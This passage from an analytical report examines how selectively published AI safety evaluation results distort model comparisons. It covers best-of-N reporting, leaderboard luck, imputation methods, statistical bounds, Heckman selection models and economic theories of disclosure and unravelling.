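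Here $\varphi(a)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $a$, and $\Phi(a)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $a$, which is also the share of results the developer publishes. The fraction comes from averaging $z$ over that area. The slope of $\varphi(z)$ is $-z\varphi(z)$, so the integral of $z\varphi(z)$ up to $a$ is $-\varphi(a)$, and dividing by $\Phi(a)$ gives the average.

With a mean of 10%, a standard deviation of 5 points and a cut-off of 10%, $a$ is 0, the fraction is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.8, and the published mean is about 6%. Any rival that truly averages between 6% and 10%, and publishes everything, will look more dangerous than this model although it is safer. (A normal curve allows a few impossible rates below zero. Excluding them gives 6.4% instead of 6%.)

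A looser cut-off distorts the published mean less. With a cut-off of 15%, the developer publishes 84% of its results, and their mean is 8.6%. The distortion is also smaller when a model's results vary less. With a standard deviation of 2 points and a cut-off of 10%, the published mean is 8.4%. So if two developers apply the same cut-off to models with the same true mean, the model with more variable results will look safer.

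Running more tests doesn't help, because the published mean just settles closer to 6%.

### The best of ten equal versions

A developer can also gain from luck by publishing only its best score, as on Chatbot Arena. Suppose it makes ten versions of a model, all of which truly give harmful responses 10% of the time. It tests each one on 500 prompts and publishes only the lowest rate.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces a table from a 2006 paper by the decision analysts Smith and Winkler. On average, the best score among two equally good options exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations of the measurement error, among three by 0.85 and among ten by 1.54. (The formula that Singh and colleagues used for identical variants on Chatbot Arena is an approximation for large numbers, and would give about 2.1 for ten.) With 500 prompts and a true rate of 10%,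 the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, so a developer that publishes the best of ten results can expect to report a rate of about 7.9%. A rival with a true rate of 9%, tested once, would usually look worse.

Ten equal versions with independent errors are close to the worst case. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, spacing their true values one standard deviation apart cuts the expected gain from 0.85 to 0.22, because the option that looks best is then usually the best one. Correlated errors also reduce the gain. Versions of one model tested on the same prompts will tend to fail on many of the same ones, so a real developer would probably gain less than 1.54 standard deviations.

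*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that larger tests also reduce the gain. If errors are normally distributed, quadrupling the number of prompts halves the gain in the average score. The developer in the example would publish about 9.3% if it tested on 5,000 prompts instead of 500.

Leaderboards have a similar problem even when nobody withholds anything, because the top score among many models is probably inflated by luck. To estimate by how much, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full set. On 14 benchmarks, mostly of capability, they estimated that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high.

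On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 models. When models are this close, even a small gap in the record can change which one ranks first.

### When openness looks like danger

Withholding results makes a model look safer than it is, and a model that is easy to test can look more dangerous. In the example, a journalist who lists every published rate of 10% or more will find three for model B and none for model A, although A has the two worst results.

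The effect is stronger when outsiders do the testing. Suppose model B has 10 hidden flaws and anyone can download it, while model A has 20 and is hard to access. Ten groups test B and two test A, and each group has a one-in-ten chance of finding any given flaw. On average, the groups would find between six and seven of B's flaws and about four of A's, so B would have more known flaws even though it has half as many in total.

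Ulurmak and Kurban argue that gaps in testing and reporting can affect whether open or closed models look safer. Anyone can get white-box access to an open model, so more known failures in open models may reflect "greater testability". Closed developers can publish internal tests that no outsider could run. The length of a safety report may reflect whether a company has the staff to write it rather than how safe its model is.

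They also point out that academics and developers have opposite reasons to be selective. Academics have an incentive to publish new attacks that work, while failed attacks and failed attempts to repeat an attack may never appear. Developers have more reason to emphasise the defences they tested and leave out attacks they did not run. These biases won't necessarily cancel out, because a popular open model may attract dozens of academic attacks while its developer's report gives little detail.

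It helps to know how much testing produced each count. In the example, each group finds on average one flaw in B and two in A, which correctly ranks B as safer. But a reader can calculate those averages only if the groups that find nothing also publish. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend that researchers register attacks and defences before testing and keep the null results.

Filling a gap with an estimate can also change the order. In Ulurmak and Kurban's ten-model comparison, GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 do best against a single jailbreak attempt, both scoring 0.95 on a scale where higher is safer, with Llama 4 at 0.84. Against a hundred attempts, Llama 4 comes first with 0.52, ahead of GPT-5.3 at 0.40 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.37. But of those last three scores, only Claude's comes directly from a public source, so Llama 4's lead depends on indirect evidence. Ulurmak and Kurban warn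 against reading their table as a ranking.

### Averages over different tests

Missing results can mislead readers even if nobody left them out to favor one model. If one model's results come mostly from easy tests and another's mostly from hard ones, their averages are not comparable.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, measured this effect by simulation. Each simulated system had an ability and each test a difficulty, and the chance of success depended on the difference between them. Kang knew the true ranking because he or she had set the abilities. Kang then removed some results, ranked the systems by the simple average of the rest, and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

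One simulation ranked eight security products by their simple average score across six types of attack. The correlation between this ranking and the true one was 1.000 with every result present, but fell to 0.809 with 67% of the results present. One weak product faced only easy attacks, such as port scans, while the best faced mainly hard ones. With these gaps, the simple average put the third-best product first and the second-best fifth.

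Kang also varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the range of test difficulty from small to extreme. The correlation fell as low as 0.24 when the gaps depended on difficulty, but never below 0.77 when they were random. So missing results alone caused only moderate errors, and severe errors occurred only when systems were tested on tests of unequal difficulty.

A small calculation in the paper shows how two systems with very different abilities can get the same average score. A strong system with an ability of 2.0, tested at a difficulty of 1.0, should succeed about 73% of the time. So should a weak system with an ability of −0.5, tested at a difficulty of −1.5, because each system's ability is one unit above its test's difficulty.

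These simulations show what can go wrong but not how often it does, because the data were synthetic and some of the gaps were arranged to favour weak systems. Kang also reports that item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty together, recovered the true order almost perfectly. The test favoured this method, because the data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes.

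In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested six models on four safety benchmarks, a missing score changed which model looked safer. With plain prompts, Gemini 3 Pro gave safe responses 89.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 85.2%. But Gemini's figure leaves out the hardest benchmark, which measures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered those questions by mistake, so the study discarded the responses. Opus gave safe responses to only 49% of the sycophancy questions. On the other three benchmarks, it gave safe responses about 94% of the time, which puts it ahead of Gemini.

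Comparing the shared tests works in this case because the gap was unrelated to how Gemini 3 Pro would have scored. It fails for models A and B because A's developer chose which results to publish after seeing them. Adjusting for difficulty would also fail. A beats B by an average of 3 points on the tests they share, so the adjustment would predict rates of roughly 8% and 9% for A on tests 4 and 5, but A's real rates were 20% and 22%.

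### Two ways to score the same answers

Most reports score each test with one method, so readers don't learn what another method would have shown. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used two methods to score the same 11,622 responses. The responses came from a pair of benchmarks that check that a model refuses dangerous requests but not harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. One method searched for keywords typical of refusals, and the other had a language model judge each response.

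The two methods often disagreed, and the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. DeepSeek's model became 14.2 points softer on borderline requests when scored by keywords, but moved 3.6 points the other way when scored by the judge. The measured rate of information leaking between parts of a system was 39.3% with keywords and 4.4% with the judge. Only one finding, a large drop in needless refusals, was much the same under both methods.

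The judge is probably more reliable than the keyword search, because an agent's long reasoning can cause errors in the search. A second model agreed with the judge on about 95% of the responses it checked, though a third agreed less closely on a small sample. An earlier version of the paper used the keyword method, contrary to its registered plan, so careful researchers can make this mistake too.

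The form of the question can also change which model looks safer. On 70 sycophancy questions in multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57.1% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 42.1% of the time. When the models answered the same questions in their own words, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. It is unclear how much of this reversal came from the format, because the scoring also differed. Multiple-choice answers were matched to a key, while a model judged the open ones. The sample was also small, and on the full set of 500 multiple-choice questions, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%.

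On that larger set, the ranking also reversed when the software split the tasks into pieces, with GPT-5.2 scoring 45.8% and Opus 32.2%. The average change across the five models tested was only 0.4 points, because some models improved and others got worse. A developer could therefore put either model first by publishing only the more flattering set-up, without leaving out any questions.

### When a gap is harmless

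A gap leaves two models in the right order if it makes both look safer by about the same amount, or by amounts that differ less than the models' true scores do. In the five-test example, the gap made A look 6 points safer than it was and had no effect on B, but the true difference between them was only 2 points.

Accidental gaps often meet this condition. Suppose a computer fault had destroyed the results of the same two tests for both models. B would still have looked safer after the loss of any of the ten possible pairs except tests 4 and 5, the pair that A's developer withheld. A random gap can therefore reverse a ranking, but someone who has seen the results can reliably do so by choosing which ones to withhold.

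Selective reporting can also leave the ranking of models unchanged if every developer follows the same rule in similar conditions. If they all publish the best score from ten equally good versions, each tested on the same number of prompts, all the published scores will be too good by about the same amount. A cautious rule distorts the comparison if only one developer follows it. Anthropic's practice of reporting only Sonnet 5's highest biology scores is sensible for deciding whether to release the model, but it makes Sonnet 5 look more dangerous when compared with a rival that was tested once.

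Readers also lose little if they could have predicted the missing score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark are enough to reproduce most of the pattern in their grid of public scores. But the grid has more scores for popular models and benchmarks, which violates an assumption behind the usual guarantees for such predictions. The predictions are also most likely to miss safety failures that nobody expected.

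Finally, a gap may be too small to matter, and evaluators can partly check this. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, was missing 232 outputs, or 1.15% of the total. Its developers rescored the models on only the writing tasks that every model had completed. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same. Seven models moved within the middle, but none moved outside its published margin of error.

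This check shows that any difference in difficulty between the missing tasks and the rest had little effect on the ranking, but it can't show what the missing outputs looked like. The total of 1.15% is also a little too reassuring, because 140 of the 232 missing outputs were from Muse Spark 1.1, about an eighth of the outputs it should have written.

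## Can statistics correct for results nobody reported?

The simplest way to handle a missing result is to fill in an estimate, which statisticians call imputation. In the two-model example, A leads B by 4, 3 and 2 points on the shared tests, an average of 3 points. Subtracting 3 points from B's rates on the two tests that A's developer withheld gives estimates of 8% and 9% for A. With these added to its published rates of 4%, 6% and 8%, A averages 7%, so it still looks safer than B, which averages 10%.

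This answer is wrong because the withheld rates were 20% and 22%, so A's true average is 12%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that A's missing results follow the same pattern as its published ones, as they might if they were missing at random (MAR).

### Predicting scores from other scores

More elaborate kinds of imputation use many models and tests at once. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a program called BenchPress to fill in the blanks in their grid of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. BenchPress first stretches out percentages near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together, and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

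$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x}_m + \bar{x}_b - \bar{x} + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

The first three terms combine the model's average, the benchmark's average and the overall average. The last two adjust for how well this model suits this benchmark, using two numbers for the model ($u$) and two for the benchmark ($v$). BenchPress chooses these numbers to fit the public scores, then converts its predictions back to the original scale.

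Two such factors accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models in parts of the grid with no gaps. One roughly tracks general capability, and the other separates benchmarks by subject, with long documents and coding at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other.

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid some of each model's published scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, and 4.43 points on an updated grid from August 2026 with 129 models and 253 benchmarks. BenchPress typically ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly when their true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart. But some predictions were much further off. A range had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time, which is too wide to separate two models as close as A and B.

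The main problem for safety comparisons is that this test could use only published scores. It measures how well BenchPress recovers published scores hidden at random, which may be very different from how well it would predict scores that developers chose to withhold. Model A illustrates this on a small scale. If we hide its three published rates one at a time and predict each from A's lead on the other two tests, we get 5.5%, 6% and 6.5%. Each prediction is within 1.5 points of the published rate, so the method looks very accurate, but its predictions for the two withheld tests are off by 12 and 13 points.

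Most of the benchmarks in the grid also measure capability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found each benchmark's closest match among the others. The typical correlation between the two was 0.97, and the lowest was 0.62, for the benchmark named "Safety". One benchmark is weak evidence, but safety may well be harder to predict than capability, since it depends partly on what a developer trains a model to refuse.

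BenchPress could still help outsiders look for selective reporting. They could record its predictions for tests that a developer left out, then run those tests themselves. If the real scores were consistently worse than predicted for omitted tests, but not for published ones, that would be evidence that the developer had withheld bad results.

A newer method, from *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), compares models by their actual answers to similar questions, even if no two models answered the same ones. Combining it with a BenchPress-style method reduced the average error by up to 28%, from 9.6 to 6.9 points on one collection of tests. Models that give similar answers elsewhere might also behave similarly on a missing safety test. But Helm and colleagues also tested their method by hiding results they already had, so the same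 objection applies.

Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, point out that classical methods for filling in tables assume that entries are missing at random. They trained a neural network on more than a million artificial tables, including some where an entry's value could affect whether it was missing. In principle, such a network could learn to recognise when a developer had removed the bad scores from a table. But it would have to infer the developer's rule for removing scores from those that remained, and several rules could leave the same scores behind.

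### Ranking without filling in scores

A reader who wants only a ranking doesn't need to estimate the missing scores. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) ranks language systems by considering every position a system could have taken on a test it missed. Suppose X beats Y on a test that Z did not take. Z could have come first, second or last, so it beats X in one of the three possible rankings and Y in two. The method gives Z a third of a win over X and two-thirds of a win over Y, then adds up the wins across all tests.

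If neither of two systems took a test, each gets half a win over the other. This treats a missing result as uninformative. In the two-model example, A beats B on three tests, and both get half a win on each of the two tests A is missing, so A leads by 4 wins to 1.

A would also win with the full results, by 3 to 2, although B has the lower average rate. Counting wins ignores their size, so A's three narrow wins outweigh its two heavy losses. Himmi and colleagues use rankings because scores on different tests may have different scales. That is a good reason when comparing translation quality with speed, for example, but in a safety comparison the size of a failure usually matters.

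### Can a test show that gaps are harmless?

Imputation would be easier to defend if analysts could first test whether results were left out selectively. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) tried such a test in a different field in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*. They collected 2,507 comparisons of analytical methods from scientific papers and found numerical costs for only 45.3% of them. They worried that researchers might publish computing costs when AI was cheap and leave them out when it was expensive.

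In the 1,122 comparisons where AI replaced an older method, they tested whether papers were more likely to give numerical costs when AI had performed better, and found no link. If no link existed, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 81% of the time.

This offers limited reassurance, because the test compared cost reporting with performance rather than with cost. If researchers hid high costs equally often whether AI performed well or badly, the test would not have detected it. The collection also excluded papers that gave no indication of cost, which may include the most selective ones.

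Other figures from Manso and colleagues raise some doubt. Numerical costs were available for 46% of comparisons with scientific computing, such as physical simulations, where AI was usually cheaper, and for 36% of comparisons with traditional statistics, where AI was usually more expensive. Different reporting habits across fields could explain this, but so could selective reporting.

A better test needs at least rough information about the hidden quantity itself. Manso and colleagues recorded whether AI was cheaper or more expensive in every comparison, including those without exact figures, so they could have checked whether exact figures were more common when AI was cheaper. A similar check would be possible in safety reporting if a developer stated whether its model passed each test but gave exact scores for only some.

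### Bounds and tipping points

A harmful-response rate must be between 0% and 100%, so an analyst can calculate a model's lowest and highest possible averages without guessing the missing results. A's average would be (4 + 6 + 8 + 0 + 0)/5, or 3.6%, if it scored 0% on both missing tests, and 43.6% if it scored 100% on both. B's average of 10% lies between these bounds, so readers cannot tell from the published results which model is safer.

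The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind around 1990 as an alternative to assumptions that the data could not support. For results given as percentages, the gap between the bounds in points equals the percentage of results missing. A is missing 40%, so its bounds are 40 points apart. Stanford HAI's table of safety benchmarks has only 5 of 63 results, so bounds on the overall average would be 92 points apart, which makes them nearly useless.

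Extra assumptions can narrow the bounds. If readers assume that A's developer withheld its worst results, each missing rate must be at least 8%, which raises the lower bound to 6.8%. If they also assume that no model of this kind would exceed 30% on these tests, the upper bound falls to 15.6%. B's 10% is still inside the range, but readers can see how much each assumption narrows it and reject any they don't believe.

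It is often more useful to ask how bad the missing results would have to be to reverse the ranking. This is the tipping point. For A to average 10% like B, its five rates would have to add up to 50. The three published rates add up to 18, so the other two would have to add up to 32, or 16% each on average. That is 10 points above A's published average of 6%. In general,

$$\text{extra needed in the missing results} = \frac{\text{rival's mean} - \text{published mean}}{\text{share missing}}$$

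For A this is (10 − 6)/0.4, or 10 points. If A had the same published average but only a tenth of its results were missing, the missing results would have to be 40 points worse than the published ones, so readers could be fairly confident in the ranking.

If both developers have withheld results, the tipping point depends on the difference between their missing rates. Suppose B's developer had also withheld the results of tests 4 and 5. The published rates would then add up to 18 for A and 27 for B. The ranking would reverse if A's missing rates were on average more than 4.5 points higher than B's. They were 9.5 points higher.

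Someone still has to judge whether results beyond the tipping point are plausible. A's worst published rate is 8%, and B's rates on the two missing tests are only 11% and 12%, so a trusting reader might wrongly conclude that A could hardly average 16%. A reader who knew that the developer had seen all five results before choosing three to publish would have reason to be more careful.

Neither method finds the right answer, but both make clear what is unknown. An imputed average of 7% looks like a measurement, and readers can't tell from it that the ranking depends on an untestable assumption. The statement "B is safer if A's missing results average more than 16%" is true whatever those results are.

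### Assuming a difference between published and missing results

A pattern-mixture model extends the idea of a tipping point. The statistician Roderick Little developed models of this kind in the early 1990s. The analyst describes published and missing results as two separate groups, then combines them in proportion to their size. The public record supplies the size of both groups and the average of the published one. The analyst has to supply the difference between their averages, usually written $\delta$ (delta):

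$$\text{full mean} = \text{published mean} + \text{share missing} \times \delta$$

For A, every assumption discussed so far corresponds to some value of $\delta$:

| Assumption about A's missing results | Their average | $\delta$ | A's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 0% | 0% | −6 | 3.6% |
| They resemble the published ones | 6% | 0 | 6% |
| A keeps its 3-point lead over B | 8.5% | 2.5 | 7% |
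| Tipping point | 16% | 10 | 10% |
| The true values | 21% | 15 | 12% |
| Both are 100% | 100% | 94 | 43.6% |

An analyst can report the result for several values of $\delta$, or say how likely each value is. Someone who thought $\delta$ was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 15 would give B a one-in-three chance of being the safer model, since the ranking reverses only when $\delta$ is above 10. Expressing a vague suspicion about a developer as a number gives others something specific to dispute.

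Evidence about $\delta$ is hard to find. Results that a developer publishes late, or that outsiders obtain later, could provide some. But a developer may be more willing to publish a mildly embarrassing result late than a terrible one, in which case the late results would make $\delta$ look too small.

Another approach is to model the decision to publish. In 2014, the statistician John Copas and colleagues proposed a correction for medical trials in which researchers had probably measured an outcome but left it out because it was not statistically significant. Reviewers first judge which of the missing outcomes fit that description. The method then looks for the treatment effect $\theta$ that makes the whole record most probable:

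$$L(\theta) = \prod_{\text{reported}} f(y_i \mid \theta) \times \prod_{\text{suspected}} P(\text{not significant} \mid \theta)$$

Each reported result $y_i$ contributes its probability density to the likelihood, while each suspected omission contributes only the probability that its result was not significant. A large treatment effect would make many non-significant results unlikely, so the correction usually moves the estimate toward zero. Copas and colleagues found that the correction could be large enough to overturn a claim of significance.

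An analyst could do the same for a developer that withholds harmful-response rates above a known cut-off. Suppose readers expect 100 test results for a model, but the developer publishes only 50, with an average of 6%, and readers know that it withholds any rate above 10%. If the developer ran all 100 tests, half of the rates were above 10%. If the rates also follow a normal curve, their true average is 10%.

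But the developer may have run only 60 tests and withheld 10 results. If it skipped the other 40 tests for reasons unrelated to their results, five-sixths of its rates were below the cut-off, and the same calculation gives a true average of about 6.9%. The published average and the cut-off are the same in both cases, so readers need to know which missing tests the developer ran to apply the correction.

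The spread of the published rates can distinguish the two cases only if the rates follow a normal curve exactly. The standard deviation would then be about 3 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second, but a slightly different curve could produce the same difference.

### Heckman's two equations

Copas's method relies on people to judge which results are suspicious. In 1979, the economist James Heckman published a model meant to estimate the selection from the data instead. In the standard example, economists can see what people earn only if they have jobs, and people who could earn only a little may be less likely to take one. The average observed wage would then overstate what people could earn on average.

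Heckman used one equation for whether a result appears and another for the result itself. For safety tests, they could be

$$\text{result } i \text{ is public if } w_i\gamma + u_i > 0$$

$$y_i = x_i\beta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the harmful-response rate. The known influences on publication are $w_i$, the known influences on the rate are $x_i$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ measure their effects. Everything else that affects publication goes into $u_i$, and everything else that affects the rate goes into $\varepsilon_i$. The model assumes that $u_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$.

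If $\rho$ is zero, publication depends only on things the analyst can see, and the results are MAR. If developers tend to hide bad results, an unexpectedly high rate goes with a lower chance of publication, so $\rho$ is negative. The average published rate is then

$$x_i\beta + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(w_i\gamma)}{\Phi(w_i\gamma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon_i$. The second term is the bias. Its fraction also appears in the formula for a developer that publishes only rates below a cut-off, which is the special case where $\rho$ is −1. The fraction grows as publication becomes less likely. It is about 0.29 when the chance of publication is 84%, 0.80 when the chance is 50% and 1.75 when it is 10%.

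In Heckman's method, the analyst first uses all the cells, including the blank ones, to estimate how likely each result was to be published, and calculates the fraction for each. The analyst then fits the published rates using both $x_i$ and the fraction. This gives an estimate of $\rho\sigma$, so the analyst can remove the bias and predict what the rates would have been without selection.

The second step needs an instrument, something that affects whether a result is reported but not the result itself. Suppose expensive models have fewer published results than cheap ones, and lower published rates of unsafe behavior. They may be safer, or their developers may be hiding more bad results. If price is the only thing that affects publication, the data can't show which explanation is right.

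Suppose a lottery gives some developers space for long safety reports and others space for short ones, and the two groups' models are equally safe. Developers leave out their worst results first. The long reports include 84% of results, with an average rate of 8.6%, and the short ones include 50%, with an average of 6%. Because the models are equally safe, the 2.6-point difference comes from selection. The fractions for the two groups are 0.29 and 0.80, a difference of 0.51, so each unit of the fraction lowers the published average by about 5.1 points. For the long reports, that is a bias of about 1.5 points. Adding it back to 8.6% gives roughly 10%, the true average in this example.

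The model can produce an estimate without an instrument because the fraction follows a curve, while the rest of the equation is usually a straight line. The correction then depends on the exact shape of that curve, and therefore on the assumption of a normal distribution. Economists have long considered such estimates fragile.

### How much an instrument matters

In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) combined Heckman's model with neural networks to measure how much an instrument matters. In the main experiment, Howe generated artificial data, hid about half of it, and made some kinds of cases much less likely to appear than others. The unseen influences on selection and on the outcome had a correlation of 0.9. Each method had to give ranges that would contain the true value 90% of the time, and Howe checked how often they did for the kinds of cases that rarely appeared.

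With an instrument, the two-step Heckman method produced ranges that contained the true value 88.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for neural networks with no correction and only 43.1% for reweighting. Reweighting works well when the analyst can see everything that affects selection, as in the example of cheap and expensive models. Here it did worse than no correction, even though Howe supplied the exact selection probabilities. The rare cases that did appear were the least typical of their kind, and reweighting made them count for more.

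Without an instrument, the share of the two-step method's ranges that contained the true value fell to 40.3%, still above the 28.8% for no correction. A version that fits both equations at once reached 84.7%, but this figure is misleading. The ranges contained the true value that often mainly because they were very wide, and the predictions were far from the truth on average.

The artificial data suited Heckman's model because Howe drew them from the normal distribution that the model assumes. Howe also used real data on Californian house prices and wine quality, hiding half of each dataset by a known rule and supplying an instrument. For the kinds of case that rarely appeared, the two-step method's ranges were better calibrated than those of any other method that worked from the incomplete data, but no method reached 90% for those cases.

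Howe's last experiment is the closest to a table of AI safety results. It used public benchmark tables from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from machine-learning papers until 2025. Researchers choose which benchmarks to report, and Howe had no instrument for that choice. In 8 of 13 attempts, the model failed, estimating a perfect correlation (exactly 1 or −1) between the unseen influences on reporting and the unseen part of the score. The other estimates disagreed even on the direction of the bias, with 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe presents these results as a warning rather than as estimates of selective reporting.

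### What could serve as an instrument for safety results?

Howe suggests that page limits and dataset release dates could serve as instruments for benchmark scores. Page limits might work for conference papers, where researchers have to leave something out, but they are little help with system cards, which can be as long as the developer likes.

Release dates are more promising but have problems too. A developer is less likely to report a test that came out a month before its model than one that came out a year before, partly because its staff need time to set the test up. But the age of a test can also affect the score. Developers may have trained newer models to do well on an old test, or the training data may include its questions. An analyst could compare only models released within a few weeks of each other, but there would seldom be enough of them.

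The White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. That request has three weaknesses as an instrument, although it might seem a better one because it covered every new model, safe or not.

An instrument has to make results more or less common without eliminating them. If companies fully complied with the request, there would be no early British results for the models it covers, so an analyst would have nothing to compare with the results for other models.

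The models it covers are also new and American, and probably differ in capability and safeguards from older or foreign ones. A sudden change in policy could have let researchers compare similar American models released just before and just after it. But the official who defended the request said it had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The request could also change the results. If American testers find a serious problem and the developer fixes it, the British institute will later test a safer model than it otherwise would have. The request would then fail as an instrument, which must affect only whether a result appears and not what the result is.

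A blanket request can therefore leave results missing at random and still be useless for correcting selective gaps elsewhere. Chance delays would be more useful. Suppose American officials tested models in order of arrival, and a backlog held some up for two days and others for two weeks. The British institute would have time to finish more tests on the models that reached it sooner. If the backlog had nothing to do with the models' safety, analysts could use the length of the delay as an instrument. They would need the dates each model entered and left the queue, and some assurance that officials had not let the safest models through first.

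Evaluators could also create an instrument by choosing some models and tests by lottery and getting the developers to agree, before any testing, to publish those results whatever they showed. If the lottery results averaged 10% and the results that developers chose to publish for similar models and tests averaged 6%, the 4-point difference would be a direct estimate of the effect of selection. The estimate would not require assuming a normal distribution, but it would depend on the developers publishing every result in the draw.

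## What does a developer's silence tell a reader?

Economists have studied what a seller's reasons for keeping quiet can reveal, which the statistical corrections mostly ignore. A developer with a good result would normally want people to see it, so readers may suspect that a missing result was bad. If they are suspicious enough, almost every developer does better by publishing, an effect economists call unravelling.

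### How unravelling works

Suppose five developers have run the same test, and their models give harmful responses 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the time. Readers know the five rates but not which model has which. If nobody publishes, readers expect 6% from every model. The developers at 2% and 4% publish because their results are better than that. The three models without published results now average 8%, so the developer at 6% has a reason to publish. The remaining two average 9%, so the developer at 8% publishes too. Readers can then work out that the last model's rate is 10% without seeing the result.

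Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that this doesn't require competition. For example, suppose a single seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples, and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. By the same logic, if a developer reports that its model refuses "more than 90%" of harmful requests, readers should assume a figure barely above 90%.

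Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a similar game in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but not falsify it. A buyer who can detect that something is missing adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes the missing information is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

These results depend on four assumptions: publishing costs nothing, buyers can verify what the seller tells them, they know that the seller has the information, and they draw the right conclusion when it is missing. Buyers often can't verify AI safety results. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's claim that a model is its safest yet is vague in the same way. A detailed account of the doctor's research would be more informative,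 but a patient might need years of medical training to follow it, and many customers would have the same trouble with a system card.

Grossman argues that when buyers can't verify quality, a warranty against some visible failure can replace disclosure. For example, a carmaker can promise to pay for breakdowns. An AI developer might be able to offer a similar warranty against leaks of customers' data, but it could hardly compensate the victims of a pandemic.

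### Why some developers can stay silent

In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye published a model of disclosure in which the audience isn't sure that the information exists. Suppose 120 developers have AI models whose harmful-response rates are spread evenly between 0% and 30%. Ninety of them have tested for this and 30 haven't, for reasons unrelated to safety. When a developer reports no result, readers can't tell whether it never ran the test or is hiding the result.

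In this example, the 60 tested developers with rates below 20% publish, and the 30 with rates above 20% don't. The hidden results average 25% and the 30 untested models average 15%, so readers who reason correctly expect a rate of 20% from a silent developer. A developer at 18% therefore looks better by publishing, and one at 22% looks better by staying silent. Because readers can't distinguish the two silent groups, they underestimate the rates of developers hiding bad results and overestimate the average rate of untested models.

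As testing becomes more common, it gets harder for developers to hide bad results by staying silent. If readers knew that 96% of developers had run the test, developers with rates up to 25% would publish their results.

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model keeps the assumption that everyone has a result but adds a cost to publishing it, which might come from revealing something useful to a rival. Suppose all 120 developers have run the test, and publishing costs each of them as much as looking 5 points worse would. Those below 20% again publish, but readers now expect 25% from the silent ones, since none of them is untested. A developer at 22% would look only 3 points better by publishing, which is less than the 5-point cost. If the cost were above 15 points, nobody would publish and readers would learn nothing from silence.

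A public list of the tests each developer has run would help in Dye's model but not in Verrecchia's, where readers already know that the results exist. Getting developers to publish in that case would require reducing what they lose by publishing or increasing what they lose by staying silent.

### Are people suspicious enough?

Both models still assume that the audience reasons well. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

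Players in the experiment also reported what they expected the other side to do. Senders were accurate on average, and they withheld more or less depending on how they expected receivers to react. So senders seem to have understood receivers better than receivers understood them. Readers of system cards may be in a worse position than the players, because withheld safety results seldom come out later and readers rarely learn whether they guessed right.

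Film studios provide a test outside the laboratory. They usually show films to critics before release but withhold about one in ten, according to Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012). These "cold openings" tend to be worse than average, so filmgoers should treat a lack of advance reviews as a bad sign.

Many moviegoers apparently don't infer that a film is bad when its studio withholds it from critics before release. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that these "cold openings" were associated with 10–30% more domestic box-office revenue, and with signs that fans were disappointed. The researchers warn that selection may explain part of the higher revenue, because studios choose which films to withhold and may pick ones with a loyal audience that would have come anyway.

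An earlier draft of the study, based on 856 films, found a 15% gain in domestic revenue but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. This partly supports the idea that cold openings work by keeping people uninformed, since the gain should then fade as reviews and word of mouth spread. Only 7% of the films opened cold, even though the practice seemed to pay, which the draft explains by suggesting that studios overestimate how sophisticated filmgoers are. If AI developers make the same mistake about their readers, they will publish more than they need to.

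### Health plans that stopped publishing

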